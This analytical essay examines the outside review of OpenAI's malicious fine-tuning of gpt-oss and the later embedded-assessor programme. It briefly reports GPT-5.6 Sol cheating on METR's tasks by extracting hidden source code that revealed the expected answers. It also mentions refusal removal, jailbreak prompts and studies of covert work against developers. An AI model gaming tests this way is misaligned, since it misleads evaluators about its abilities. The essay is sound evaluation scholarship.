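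Outside advice on OpenAI's own fine-tuning may well be more useful than fine-tuning by an independent group with weaker infrastructure. Estimating a worst case calls for the strongest attempt available, and OpenAI was well equipped to make it. A tester with weak infrastructure might have trained the model badly, got low scores and provided false reassurance.

However, the argument only covers repeating the training. Once OpenAI had produced the tuned model, outsiders needed only access to test it, and OpenAI gave SecureBio that access. For GPT-5, launched the same month as gpt-oss, OpenAI let outside groups test early versions, some with fewer safeguards, and gave several of them the model's written reasoning. It could have offered METR and Kang the tuned gpt-oss in the same way, and they could have tried their own tools and tasks on it.

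OpenAI's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with its threat model, which assumes a well-equipped attacker outside the company. If such attackers are realistic, some outside researchers could presumably do the same work given the money. OpenAI has not published the cost of its fine-tuning runs, and in the model card it left cost estimates for later, so it is hard to say how far beyond an evaluator's means the work was. After 5 August anyone could fine-tune gpt-oss, but by then a bad result could no longer stop the release.

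Some types of mistake are easier than others to find without running the model. Someone reading a draft can notice that the assumed attacker is vaguely defined, that a comparison is missing, or that the training data don't resemble the test. METR found problems of this sort and asked OpenAI, for example, to train on material closer to ProtocolQA and to separate failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. Transcripts can also show that a model knew the answer but misused a tool, or that it found the answer online.

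A reviewer can't tell from reading how much better the model would have done with longer training, different settings or better tools. Reviewers can suggest these changes, but in this review only OpenAI could run the experiments, which is a serious limit when the aim is to find the most a model can do. Reviewers also see only the transcripts that the developer provides, and METR doesn't say how OpenAI chose them.

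METR (2026) shows what direct access can add. In its test of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR ran its own software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. METR might have found the cheating without direct access, but only if OpenAI had run similar tasks and shared the transcripts that showed it.

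### Confidentiality, publication and payment

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, so OpenAI had to approve its public account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. OpenAI describes these terms as usual for outside assessors and says it approves what they publish "to ensure both confidentiality and factual accuracy".

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. It calls them illustrative, so the gpt-oss reviewers may have signed different terms. The excerpts let an assessor use its work for non-commercial research and publication, but only if it reveals no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing. OpenAI's description of its policy limits its objections to confidentiality and accuracy, but the published clause does not include that limit.

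The definition of confidential information covers the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. On that wording, METR's 17 recommendations would have been confidential until OpenAI agreed to their release. The definition also covers unreleased models, "including versions and snapshots thereof", and their outputs. OpenAI released gpt-oss and o4-mini but never the maliciously fine-tuned version of either, so the transcripts METR read would remain confidential under the definition.

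One excerpt of the terms limits the duty of confidentiality in two ways. The duty ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. If that clause applied here, some of the material from the summer of 2025 could become public in the summer of 2027. The excerpt also exempts research results obtained from publicly available versions of OpenAI's technology. A reviewer with those terms could test the released gpt-oss and publish the results, but could not use the more informative material from the review.

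OpenAI says that it offers all outside assessors payment, in money or in credits for using its models, and that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors, such as METR, decline it. OpenAI does not state in the model card whether SecureBio or Kang accepted payment for this review. SecureBio has since adopted a policy of disclosing in every public report whether it received funding. Under its current principles, it accepts money for only some assessments. Developers may remove confidential business information from its reports but may not hide unfavourable results.

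METR is the only reviewer that gives its own account of the review in the main documents, including how far OpenAI followed its advice. OpenAI describes what SecureBio and Kang contributed, but the paper, the model card and METR's post contain no statement about the review from either of them, and SecureBio's principles do not mention it.

### The embedded assessors of November 2026

OpenAI's terms changed little over the following year. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, again under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. In September, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors included time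 to fix problems before publication.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives detailed terms for a six-week assessment of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. These terms differ from those of the gpt-oss review in several ways.

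| | gpt-oss methodology review, 2025 | Transluce's embedded pilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | None in METR's account, only transcripts from a tuned o4-mini | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with their raw reasoning |
| Requests for more | The reviewers could ask for clarifications | OpenAI decides, and Transluce reports what it asked for and what it received |
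| Publication | OpenAI approved METR's text | Transluce controls its text, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Who receives the findings | OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group received METR's advice | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version |
| Payment | None for METR; not stated for SecureBio or Kang | None, but OpenAI pays for the computing |

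The biggest improvement is that embedded assessors can examine models directly. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will set its own priorities in assessing OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample intermediate versions of the model and run its own elicitation experiments. In the gpt-oss review, METR could only recommend such experiments.

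The assessors also have clearer rights to describe what they could not do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI's new protocols also cover conflicts of interest, which its model card did not mention in connection with SecureBio's several roles.

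OpenAI still decides how much an assessor sees. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

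Within weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed over the scope of the work. Apollo had planned to send six people for four months to study whether models might covertly work against their developers. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

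The embedded programme's first assessments concern how models behave during training and inside the company. The reviewers OpenAI commissioned for gpt-oss asked what someone who downloaded the model could turn it into, so the programme does not replace that kind of review.

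## The recommendations OpenAI adopted

OpenAI lists the recommendations it implemented in an appendix to the model card. The list has ten entries, most of them a sentence or two long. Some describe changes to the experiments, some to how OpenAI measured the results, and some only to the wording of the paper. OpenAI doesn't name the reviewer behind any entry. Six match the recommendations that METR marked as high-urgency, the label reviewers gave the ones they thought most important.

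In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had recorded the adopted items in both the paper and the model card, but the paper has no such list. Wallace and colleagues thank Kang, METR and SecureBio in their acknowledgements but don't say which experiments or passages came from their advice. Readers have to compare each adopted item with the paper to see what changed.

More training or better tools could raise the model's scores and weaken the case that it was below High, but if the scores barely move, that case becomes stronger. Removing undeserved points lowers a model's scores and makes the case easier to argue, even when the correction is right.

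### Changes to the training and tools

METR asked OpenAI to fine-tune the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA. Training mostly improves the skills it exercises, so a model trained on chemical names and multiple-choice biology might do badly at finding faults in a protocol only because it hadn't been trained to. An attacker who cared about laboratory work would train it on that skill too. METR made several recommendations about ProtocolQA because it was the only biology test on which o3 had not outscored the experts, by METR's count. A model that outscored them there might be the first that OpenAI classed as High.

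OpenAI responded with the synthetic dataset, for which o3 planted errors in protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. Because the right answer is known in advance, a grader can score each attempt without a biologist. But the training depends on the quality of o3's errors. o3 scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA, and if it planted mostly obvious mistakes, gpt-oss would have learned mainly to find those. The training task also differs from ProtocolQA, in which the model is given a failed result and has to find a remedy. Wallace and colleagues write only that they trained the model to identify the errors.

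Wallace and colleagues give neither the size of the planted-error dataset nor its separate effect. All the biology data together added 2.6 points on ProtocolQA, or about three questions. That gain can't be credited to the planted errors alone, because the training mix also included BioLP-bench, a published test of how well models understand laboratory protocols, and cloning questions from LAB-Bench, the collection that ProtocolQA comes from. They also don't mention removing the protocols behind ProtocolQA from the training set. Any overlap would have raised the score, but overestimating is the safer error in a worst-case estimate.

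In the model card, OpenAI writes that it tested such datasets "to confirm no harmful uplift", which is odd because malicious fine-tuning is supposed to produce harmful uplift (extra help a model gives its user) if it can. In the paper, Wallace and colleagues write that they built the data to "specifically target improvements" in debugging protocols, which fits that purpose much better. METR counts the recommendation as implemented. OpenAI also cites the extra protocol data in its entry on robustness checks for ProtocolQA, so two of the ten entries partly describe the same work.

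Another entry concerns hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how strongly each round of feedback changes the weights. Poor settings can make a capable model look weak, and nobody can tell from a low score alone whether this has happened. OpenAI says it agreed the best settings with internal researchers and changed them "when necessary". This is the hardest of the changes to check. Wallace and colleagues mention "mild hyperparameter tuning" only in connection with removing refusals, and they give no values or before-and-after results. They thank three colleagues for help with fine-tuning gpt-oss, which is consistent with OpenAI's account but does not confirm that any setting changed.

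For stronger scaffolding in cybersecurity, OpenAI tested best-of-k sampling, in which the model chooses among k possible actions at each step. This could be expected to help, since it could stop a single bad command from ruining a long attempt, but the gains were minor. The same model proposes the actions and chooses between them, so the method can't do much when the model fails to recognise a good action. Wallace and colleagues say a related technique, in which a language model judges several candidate answers, might still improve performance. They report no best-of-k test in biology.

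### The corrected ProtocolQA

METR's other high-urgency request about ProtocolQA was for additional robustness checks. METR reports that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed the problems and reran all the models. METR doesn't say what the problems were, but OpenAI's earlier publications suggest contamination, where a model gets an answer from the internet or its training data instead of working it out.

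In April 2025, the helpful-only version of o3 with a browser was the only model OpenAI had tested that beat the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA, scoring 43%. OpenAI warned then that online discussions of the benchmark might have contaminated the results. In July, OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent showed a lower score for the same version of o3 "as a result of further decontamination efforts". In the gpt-oss paper, o3 scores about 39%.

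The difference between 43% and 39% is about four questions out of 108, but it moved o3 from just above the median expert to just below. With its April score, o3 had beaten at least one of OpenAI's expert baselines on all four biology tests, but after the correction it had beaten one on only three. METR's count of three out of four fits the April score only if one compares o3 with the higher ProtocolQA baseline, 54%, and the lower of the two tacit knowledge baselines. An error of a few points on one test could therefore change how close a model seemed to the High threshold.

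OpenAI describes the correction more narrowly than METR does. It leaves the correction out of the entry on robustness checks, but writes in the entry on the criteria for High that it reran o3 on ProtocolQA with a blocklist "to ensure consistency". Both accounts could be accurate. If OpenAI had tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss only on the newer version, o3 would have been the main model that needed a new score.

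Wallace and colleagues say the blocklist covers sites such as protocols.io, where scientists share laboratory procedures. OpenAI adds in the model card that an automated classifier flagged transcripts that looked like cheating and that staff reviewed each one.

The correction strengthens one of OpenAI's two arguments about absolute risk and weakens the other. Lower scores put the models further below the experts, which supports the conclusion that gpt-oss was below High. But lowering o3's score also narrows its lead over the fine-tuned gpt-oss on this test, from about 15 points with the April figure of 43% to 11 with the corrected figure. Rerunning o3 therefore made the comparison more accurate but less favourable to OpenAI.

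Blocking the answers makes sense because the test is meant to show whether a model can diagnose a new failure, and a copied answer doesn't show that. However, a real attacker can browse without a blocklist. When someone follows a well-documented procedure, a model that finds the original protocol and spots the difference may be as useful as one that reasons its way to the fault. The corrected test therefore measures the model's own reasoning more accurately, but it is a worse measure of what the model can do with unrestricted web access.

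### A protocol test that is not online

OpenAI also responded to the worry about contamination with a new test, TroubleshootingBench. The model card lists it under robustness checks, along with the extra training data and a check that the model never refused. For what appears to be the same recommendation, METR credits OpenAI with the corrected ProtocolQA, and it mentions TroubleshootingBench only in a footnote about o3. Neither account alone covers everything OpenAI did about contamination.

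OpenAI chose the 52 protocols from more than 100 submissions. Each has three questions, but Wallace and colleagues used only one per protocol. Some protocols are not entirely private, because contributors could adapt a published procedure if they changed at least several steps, so a model might have seen a similar procedure before.

The small number of questions makes the test's scores imprecise. For a score of 25.7% on 52 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is √(0.257 × 0.743 / 52), or about 6 percentage points. Using all 156 questions would have reduced it to 3.5 points at best, because questions about the same protocol are not fully independent. OpenAI acknowledged in April that its usual confidence intervals can be too narrow for very small datasets. Those intervals reflect how much a model's answers vary between attempts, but not all of the variation between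 questions. The human threshold is also fairly imprecise, since the 80th percentile of 12 experts is close to the third-best score.

OpenAI could not know in advance how a new test would affect its conclusions. The low scores supported the finding from ProtocolQA, without the worry that the answers had been published. But gpt-oss also had its clearest lead over rival open-weight models on this test, which was some of the best evidence against OpenAI's claim that the release added little.

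OpenAI kept using the test after the gpt-oss review. GPT-5's main reasoning model scored one point above o3 on it, and in 2026 OpenAI still listed it with ProtocolQA among the biology tests for GPT-5.5 Instant.

### Which virology test?

The virology entry is the hardest to match with published results. OpenAI says it ran text-only versions of SecureBio's test to make the models easier to compare, and also ran the "final 322-question dataset", but its documents describe the test in several ways.

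| Where the test appears | Questions | Format | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 card, April 2025 | 350 | One answer | 40% |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss card, results | 350 | Multiple choice | 40% |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss card, appendix | 322 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Wallace and colleagues | 101, text only | Several answers | 22%, on the version with images |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 card | 350 | Several answers | 22.1% |

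OpenAI explained part of this in the GPT-5 system card. Its earlier system cards used questions with only one answer to select. SecureBio later produced a harder version with several answers to select, and OpenAI adopted it on SecureBio's recommendation. SecureBio is therefore the most likely source of the same advice in the gpt-oss review.

The change of format has a large effect on scores. On a question with five statements, a guess has a one in five chance of being right if only one statement is correct. If one or more statements may be correct and the marker accepts only the exact set, there are 31 possible answers, and a guess succeeds about 3% of the time. This helps to explain why the experts' average is so much lower on the newer version.

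The 40% baseline in the results section of the gpt-oss card belongs to the older format, so OpenAI was probably still reporting the old test there, although the card also says OpenAI had updated the test to the latest version. A later web edition of the card has the same 350 questions and the same 40%. In the paper, Wallace and colleagues say they replaced the older test with SecureBio's. Neither the card nor the paper gives scores for the 322-question set, and OpenAI doesn't explain how a text-only model took a test with images.

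The models still compared well with people after the move to the new version. In SecureBio's tests for the GPT-5 card, o3 scored 42.0% on the version with images, while human experts scored 22.6% on questions chosen to suit each expert. On the text-only questions, o3 scored 44.8% and its helpful-only version scored 40.4%.

Removing the image questions makes the comparison between gpt-oss and models that can process images fairer. It also hides the fact that gpt-oss is less useful in a laboratory because it can't process an image of a gel or a culture dish, a limitation OpenAI mentions elsewhere in the model card. The removal is reasonable for a worst-case estimate, because an attacker could describe the image in words or use a second model to do so. But the 101 text-only questions have no separate expert baseline, and the experts' 22% score on the original set may not apply to them.

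### Repeated attempts and refusals

METR also asked for plots of how biology and cybersecurity scores rise with more computation at run time. A single attempt can understate what a patient attacker would get from a model. OpenAI says it added plots for both fields, but METR credits it with a plot for "one eval", the tacit knowledge test in biology. METR's count is too low, since Wallace and colleagues also plot the success rate on professional hacking exercises against the number of attempts and show how best-of-k sampling performs as k grows.

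In biology, however, the only plot covers a multiple-choice test. The consensus method used in the plot helps when a model's mistakes are scattered. If a model chooses the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a vote over many attempts will nearly always be right. But the vote will nearly always be wrong if the model chooses one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. With enough attempts, the consensus score approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Wallace and colleagues' flat curve suggests that many of the model's errors were consistent, so voting could not remove them.

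They have no such plot for ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench, the two tests that matter most to the argument that gpt-oss was below High in biology. Free-text answers are harder to put to a vote because someone has to decide which ones mean the same thing. OpenAI could have counted how often at least one of several answers was right, as it did for the hacking exercises, but that would probably have overstated the benefit to a novice. A hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked, while a novice with ten suggested fixes for a failed experiment may have to try them one by one in the laboratory.

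METR asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, and to separate failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability. If a test counts refusals as wrong answers, the model looks less capable than it is, so separating the two can only raise the estimate of what an attacker could get from it. OpenAI says it reported the rates "pre- and post-naughtification", apparently its internal name for removing refusals.

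Wallace and colleagues report that, among the biology tests, the original model refused substantially only on the Gryphon questions, but they don't give refusal rates for each test. METR accepted the separate scores for the version trained only to stop refusing, which let readers work out much of whether refusals had hidden the model's abilities. On ProtocolQA, for example, that version scored four points lower than the original. If refusals had been hiding the model's ability to debug protocols, its score should have risen.

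Refusals can distort the scores of rival models in the same way. OpenAI did not explain in the August model card how it dealt with this on the long-form biology questions. In the later web edition, it added that it had used jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. Wallace and colleagues had already said so in the paper. They had also used rejection sampling, which here means repeating a question until the model answers instead of refusing.

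### Changes to the wording

The remaining entries mostly concern explanations, which can change what a reader concludes from gpt-oss's scores but not what the model was able to do.

OpenAI says it specified who the experts were and how it calculated their baselines. Wallace and colleagues do this fairly well for tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, reporting that the experts had doctorates in a relevant field of biology and at least a year of laboratory experience. For the Gryphon questions, they give only an "approximate" baseline of 20% and don't say who the experts were or how many took part.

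Even with the added detail, it is still unclear what the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA means. The paper labels it the 80th percentile, but OpenAI called it the consensus score in its cards for gpt-oss, o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, so the paper's label is probably wrong. The term "consensus" is also unclear, because the scientists who took ProtocolQA wrote their own answers and OpenAI doesn't say how it combined them.

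METR also asked OpenAI to clarify what it assumed about the computing power, expertise and data available to "low-resource actors", since this determines whose abilities the experiment estimates. OpenAI says it added clarifying language to the paper, and METR accepts the paper's description of the assumed attacker as a response. But that attacker is an expert with perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing. The paper never uses the term "low-resource", which fits such an attacker only by comparison with a company that could build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

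Assuming a wealthy attacker is right for a worst-case estimate, since more resources should produce higher scores, but it is less informative about what people with little money could do. The closest evidence for them is the separate result for removing refusals. They would not have to remove refusals themselves, because Wallace and colleagues note that others have published "uncensored" versions of many open models. Removing refusals also brought most of the gain on the Gryphon questions, so the most expensive parts of the experiment may matter least to someone with a small budget.

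OpenAI is also inconsistent about cost. In its summary of the changes, it says it clarified the costs of adversarial fine-tuning, but in the appendix it leaves cost estimates for follow-up work, and the only amount it gives in the paper is the attacker's assumed budget. Cost largely determines how easily someone could repeat the methods after the release.

Apart from the rerun of o3, the tenth entry concerns the criteria for High capability. OpenAI says it clarified them and kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment, but METR believes OpenAI only partially addressed its request for clear criteria.

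## The recommendations OpenAI declined, and counts that do not match

OpenAI lists three recommendations it did not adopt, all marked high-urgency, and gives a short reason for each. One was to use a technique called best-of-N on every test. Another was to measure what an open-weight model adds when closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, refuse to help people who already use them. The third was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability. OpenAI kept it because it thought no other test gave the same safety signal.

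### Best-of-N on every test

In best-of-N, a model answers the same question N times and a judge, often another language model, picks the answer to submit. This takes more computation but no further training, so OpenAI could have used it on the models it had already tuned. OpenAI replied that it had partly done such experiments elsewhere and expected limited gains from full reruns.

"Elsewhere" probably means the best-of-k experiment on the hacking exercises. OpenAI lists that experiment among the adopted recommendations, under a very similar heading, so the adopted and declined entries may be parts of the same request. Neither the experiment nor the consensus method that Wallace and colleagues tried on the tacit knowledge test brought much gain, which gives OpenAI's prediction some support.

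But neither kind of task is much like ProtocolQA or TroubleshootingBench, where the model writes a short answer of its own, so best-of-N might work differently there. In a simple model where every question is equally hard, the expected score is:

score = s × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

Here p is the chance that a single answer is right, and s is the chance that the judge picks a right answer when there is one.

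The tuned gpt-oss scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA. If it had a 28.2% chance of getting each question right, four attempts would include a right answer 73% of the time. A judge that picked out the right answer in six out of ten of those cases would bring the score to 44%, just above the median expert's 42%. If the model instead always got the same 28% of questions right and the rest wrong, repeated attempts would add nothing. The real figure is probably somewhere in between. Wallace and colleagues don't report how much the model's answers varied on the protocol tests, so readers can't tell which case is closer.

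A modest gain would still have left the tuned model below the experts. Four more points, the most that any extra method added in cybersecurity, would have put it at about 32% on ProtocolQA and 30% on TroubleshootingBench. To match the expert baselines of 42% and 36.4%, it needed about 15 more right answers on the first test and six on the second. The same gain would have mattered more in the comparison with o3, cutting o3's lead on TroubleshootingBench from 6.5 points to 2.5, unless o3 had also used best-of-N.

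Elsewhere, OpenAI is less sure that the gains would be small. Wallace and colleagues thought best-of-N might help, and OpenAI writes in the cybersecurity part of the model card that better scaffolding or elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance".

OpenAI could also have rerun only the two protocol tests. They have 160 questions in total, so four attempts at each question would have meant 640 answers. OpenAI had already made 16 attempts at each of more than 100 hacking challenges. Its reason justifies not repeating every test, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI skipped the two that mattered most in biology.

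### When a closed model refuses

OpenAI describes the refusal comparison in one sentence, which most likely means that the reviewer wanted OpenAI to score a closed model with every refusal counted as zero, then replace the refusals with an open model's answers and score the combined answers. The increase in score would show what the open model adds for someone who already has access to the closed one. It equals the average of r × o over all questions, where r is 1 if the closed model refuses and 0 if it answers, and o is the open model's score on that question. If the closed model never refuses, the increase is zero, however capable the open model is.

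OpenAI declined because its past testing had found that closed models already answered the harmless proxy questions, except those in the Gryphon test (misspelled "Griffin" in August). In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues likewise found that o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. The calculation would therefore have given a figure near zero on most tests, which would have been misleading because closed models are more likely to refuse openly malicious requests.

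This is a good reason for most of the tests, but it doesn't cover Gryphon, whose questions come closest to planning an attack. If a closed model refused all of them, it would score zero, and adding the tuned gpt-oss would raise the combined score to about 71.5%.

OpenAI's published comparison can't show this effect, because in biology it used a version of o3 that did not refuse. Wallace and colleagues chose that version as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from a closed model, either by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. That is cautious about the risk from closed models, but it may understate what an open model adds, because it assumes that refusals on closed models give no protection. Scoring every refusal as zero would assume instead that nobody ever gets around one. Publishing both sets of scores would have given readers a range.

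The extra comparison would probably not have changed OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk. Someone whose request a closed model refused could already use DeepSeek R1-0528 or Qwen 3 Thinking, which both did at least as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss on the Gryphon questions. This is a stronger argument against the recommendation than the one OpenAI gave, and OpenAI's own paper contains the evidence for it.

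Dombrowski and colleagues measured a related "safety gap", which compares one model with and without its safeguards. The gpt-oss reviewer instead proposed comparing two models, which is closer to the choice an attacker faces.

### Eight recommendations missing from the list

OpenAI received 22 recommendations and acted on 11. It gives public reasons for declining three of the others but neither describes nor explains the remaining eight. Those eight must all have been of lower urgency, because OpenAI acted on nine of the 12 high-urgency recommendations and the three it explains are the other high-urgency ones. It therefore acted on only two of the ten lower-urgency recommendations.

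OpenAI's list of adopted recommendations has ten entries instead of 11. The count of eight missing recommendations assumes that one entry combines two. If OpenAI left one out by mistake, nine are missing.

In November 2025, OpenAI wrote of the reviewers' recommendations that it had "provided rationales for those we did not adopt". It may have meant the reasons it gave reviewers privately, since METR confirms receiving explanations for its own rejected recommendations, but a reader could easily think that all the reasons are public. OpenAI also wrote that the reviewers had highlighted "decision-relevant gaps which were addressed". This is too sweeping, because OpenAI had declined a quarter of the high-urgency items.

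METR doesn't describe the missing recommendations either. It spells out its six high-urgency items but gives the rest mostly as totals by category.

| Category | METR recommended | OpenAI implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

OpenAI followed most of METR's advice on elicitation but implemented only two of its six proposals for additional evaluations. The other four could have been small variations on existing tests or tests of abilities OpenAI did not otherwise measure. METR evidently thought them less urgent, but readers can't judge how much the omissions matter.

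### Reconciling the counts

OpenAI and METR must have counted the recommendations differently. OpenAI reports 22 in all, 12 of them high-urgency, while METR counts 17 of its own, six of them high-urgency. The difference would leave SecureBio and Daniel Kang with five recommendations in total but six high-urgency ones, which is impossible.

Counts of how many of METR's recommendations OpenAI adopted also seem to differ. METR writes that OpenAI indicated in the model card that it had incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the card has no breakdown by reviewer, and METR's own table lists eight as implemented. The difference is probably the request for clear criteria for High capability, which METR classes as partially addressed and doesn't count as implemented. Including it brings the total to nine and raises the number of high-urgency recommendations implemented from five of six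 to all six.

A third mismatch concerns the lower-urgency recommendations. OpenAI reports that it acted on two from all the reviewers combined, but METR reports that OpenAI implemented three from METR alone.

A single overlap would explain all of this. Suppose SecureBio and Kang made six recommendations between them, all high-urgency, and one of them repeated something METR had marked as less urgent. If OpenAI merged the two and kept the higher label, every total works out:

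| | METR | SecureBio and Kang (inferred) | Counted twice | OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 17 | 6 | 1 | 22 |
| High-urgency | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Acted on, at least partly | 9 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| High-urgency and acted on | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Not acted on | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

This is an inference, because neither OpenAI nor METR mentions merging anything. The counts would also match if the other two reviewers made five recommendations and OpenAI counted one of METR's lower-urgency items as high-urgency. More complicated combinations of merging and relabelling are also possible.

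In both simple versions, all eight missing recommendations are METR's, and the three that OpenAI publicly declined came from SecureBio or Kang. That fits METR's account, since none of its six high-urgency items matches a declined one. If either version is right, METR has OpenAI's reasons for all eight, and nobody has published them. OpenAI would also have at least partly adopted everything METR considered urgent, but no more than half of what the other two reviewers considered urgent. METR's post would then give a more favorable picture of how OpenAI treated urgent advice than the other reviewers could have given.

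### Why the adoption rate says little

OpenAI's adoption rate depends on who counts and which recommendations they include. It can be 47% (METR's eight of 17), 50% (11 of 22), 75% (nine of 12) or 83% (METR's five of six). It is 100% if one includes only METR's high-urgency items and counts partial compliance as adoption.

All of these figures weight each item equally, so building a new test from 52 unpublished protocols counts as much as adding a description of the experts. OpenAI counts "clarifying edits to the paper" as acting on a recommendation, and two of its ten adopted entries, on the attacker's resources and the expert baselines, describe only clarifications. Refusing to drop ProtocolQA lowers OpenAI's adoption rate, even though keeping the test left more evidence in the assessment.

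The adoption rate also depends on what reviewers ask for. Developers tend to adopt small changes more often than large ones, whatever their attitude to criticism. OpenAI's limit of 14 business days kept the most demanding studies out of the count.

OpenAI also did its own scoring. It tried one form of best-of-N in one field, then listed that part as an adopted item and the rest as a declined item. Listing a single partly adopted item would have been as reasonable. OpenAI counts the request for clear criteria as adopted, but METR disagrees. METR's scoring is more independent but not especially strict, since it counts the request for plots in both fields as implemented based on a single plot.

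*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that evaluators publish detailed reports that include any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control. The developer would then state in a published response which recommendations it intends to adopt and how, and would report periodically on its progress.

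Charnock and colleagues designed this for continuous assessments of how developers use AI internally, but the reporting rules would also suit a review like the one for gpt-oss. Under them, METR would have published its outstanding recommendations, and readers could have weighed each one. Progress reports would have been less useful, because OpenAI could not have withdrawn the weights if a delayed test had produced a bad result.

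## The request for clear criteria for High capability

METR thought OpenAI had only partly met one of METR's six high-urgency recommendations. In that recommendation, METR asked what results would lead OpenAI to class a model as High capability, how OpenAI justified those criteria, and why they included ProtocolQA. Without the criteria, readers could see the fine-tuned gpt-oss model's scores but couldn't tell what score would have changed the conclusion.

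### OpenAI's two answers

OpenAI first answered that it had no simple threshold. Wallace and colleagues write that determining the risk of the release is "a holistic process that includes eval results, threat models, available safeguards, and more". According to METR, OpenAI also explained that ProtocolQA measured an ability to detect errors, which its other benchmarks could not measure. OpenAI then listed the request as implemented.

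The sentence about a holistic process goes beyond what METR asked. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group first decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, then separately decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Available safeguards therefore affect whether OpenAI should release a model, but not whether the model has High capability.

METR accepted that the answer was consistent with the Framework, but objected that OpenAI had not published its criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would need to exceed, or its reasons for them. OpenAI had asked METR to judge only whether the justifications were clear, not whether they were valid. METR was therefore objecting to the missing information and was not arguing that OpenAI had set the threshold too high.

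METR raised the matter again after reading the published paper. This time OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

OpenAI had already committed in the Framework to setting "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. If its reply referred to these thresholds, OpenAI was telling METR only that it had followed its own policy, and it gave METR no way to check.

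The passage METR removed from its post at OpenAI's request was about this recommendation. METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft to describe how OpenAI followed up, but OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. OpenAI writes in the model card that it edited the paper in response to the recommendation, but readers can't see what it changed.

### How one test could decide the classification

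According to METR, o3 had already beaten the experts on three of the four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. That would already have made it High if beating them on most tests was enough. If a model had to beat them on all four, a few more correct answers could change its classification.

OpenAI has published enough results to try out such rules. The table below compares three models without refusals. It uses o3's corrected ProtocolQA score and, where OpenAI gives two expert baselines, the lower one.

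| Test and baseline | o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions, 20% | Above | Above | Above |
| Virology, older format, 40% | Above | Above | Above |
| Tacit knowledge, 63% | Above | Above | Above |
| ProtocolQA, 42% | Below | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench, 36.4% | Below | Below | Not in its system card |
| OpenAI's decision | Below High | Below High | Treated as High |

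OpenAI's decisions don't match a rule that classes a model as High if it beats the baseline on at least *m* of the first four tests, whatever the value of *m*. All three models would be High if *m* were 1, 2 or 3, and none would be if *m* were 4. Using the higher baselines wouldn't change this, because the three models would still have identical results.

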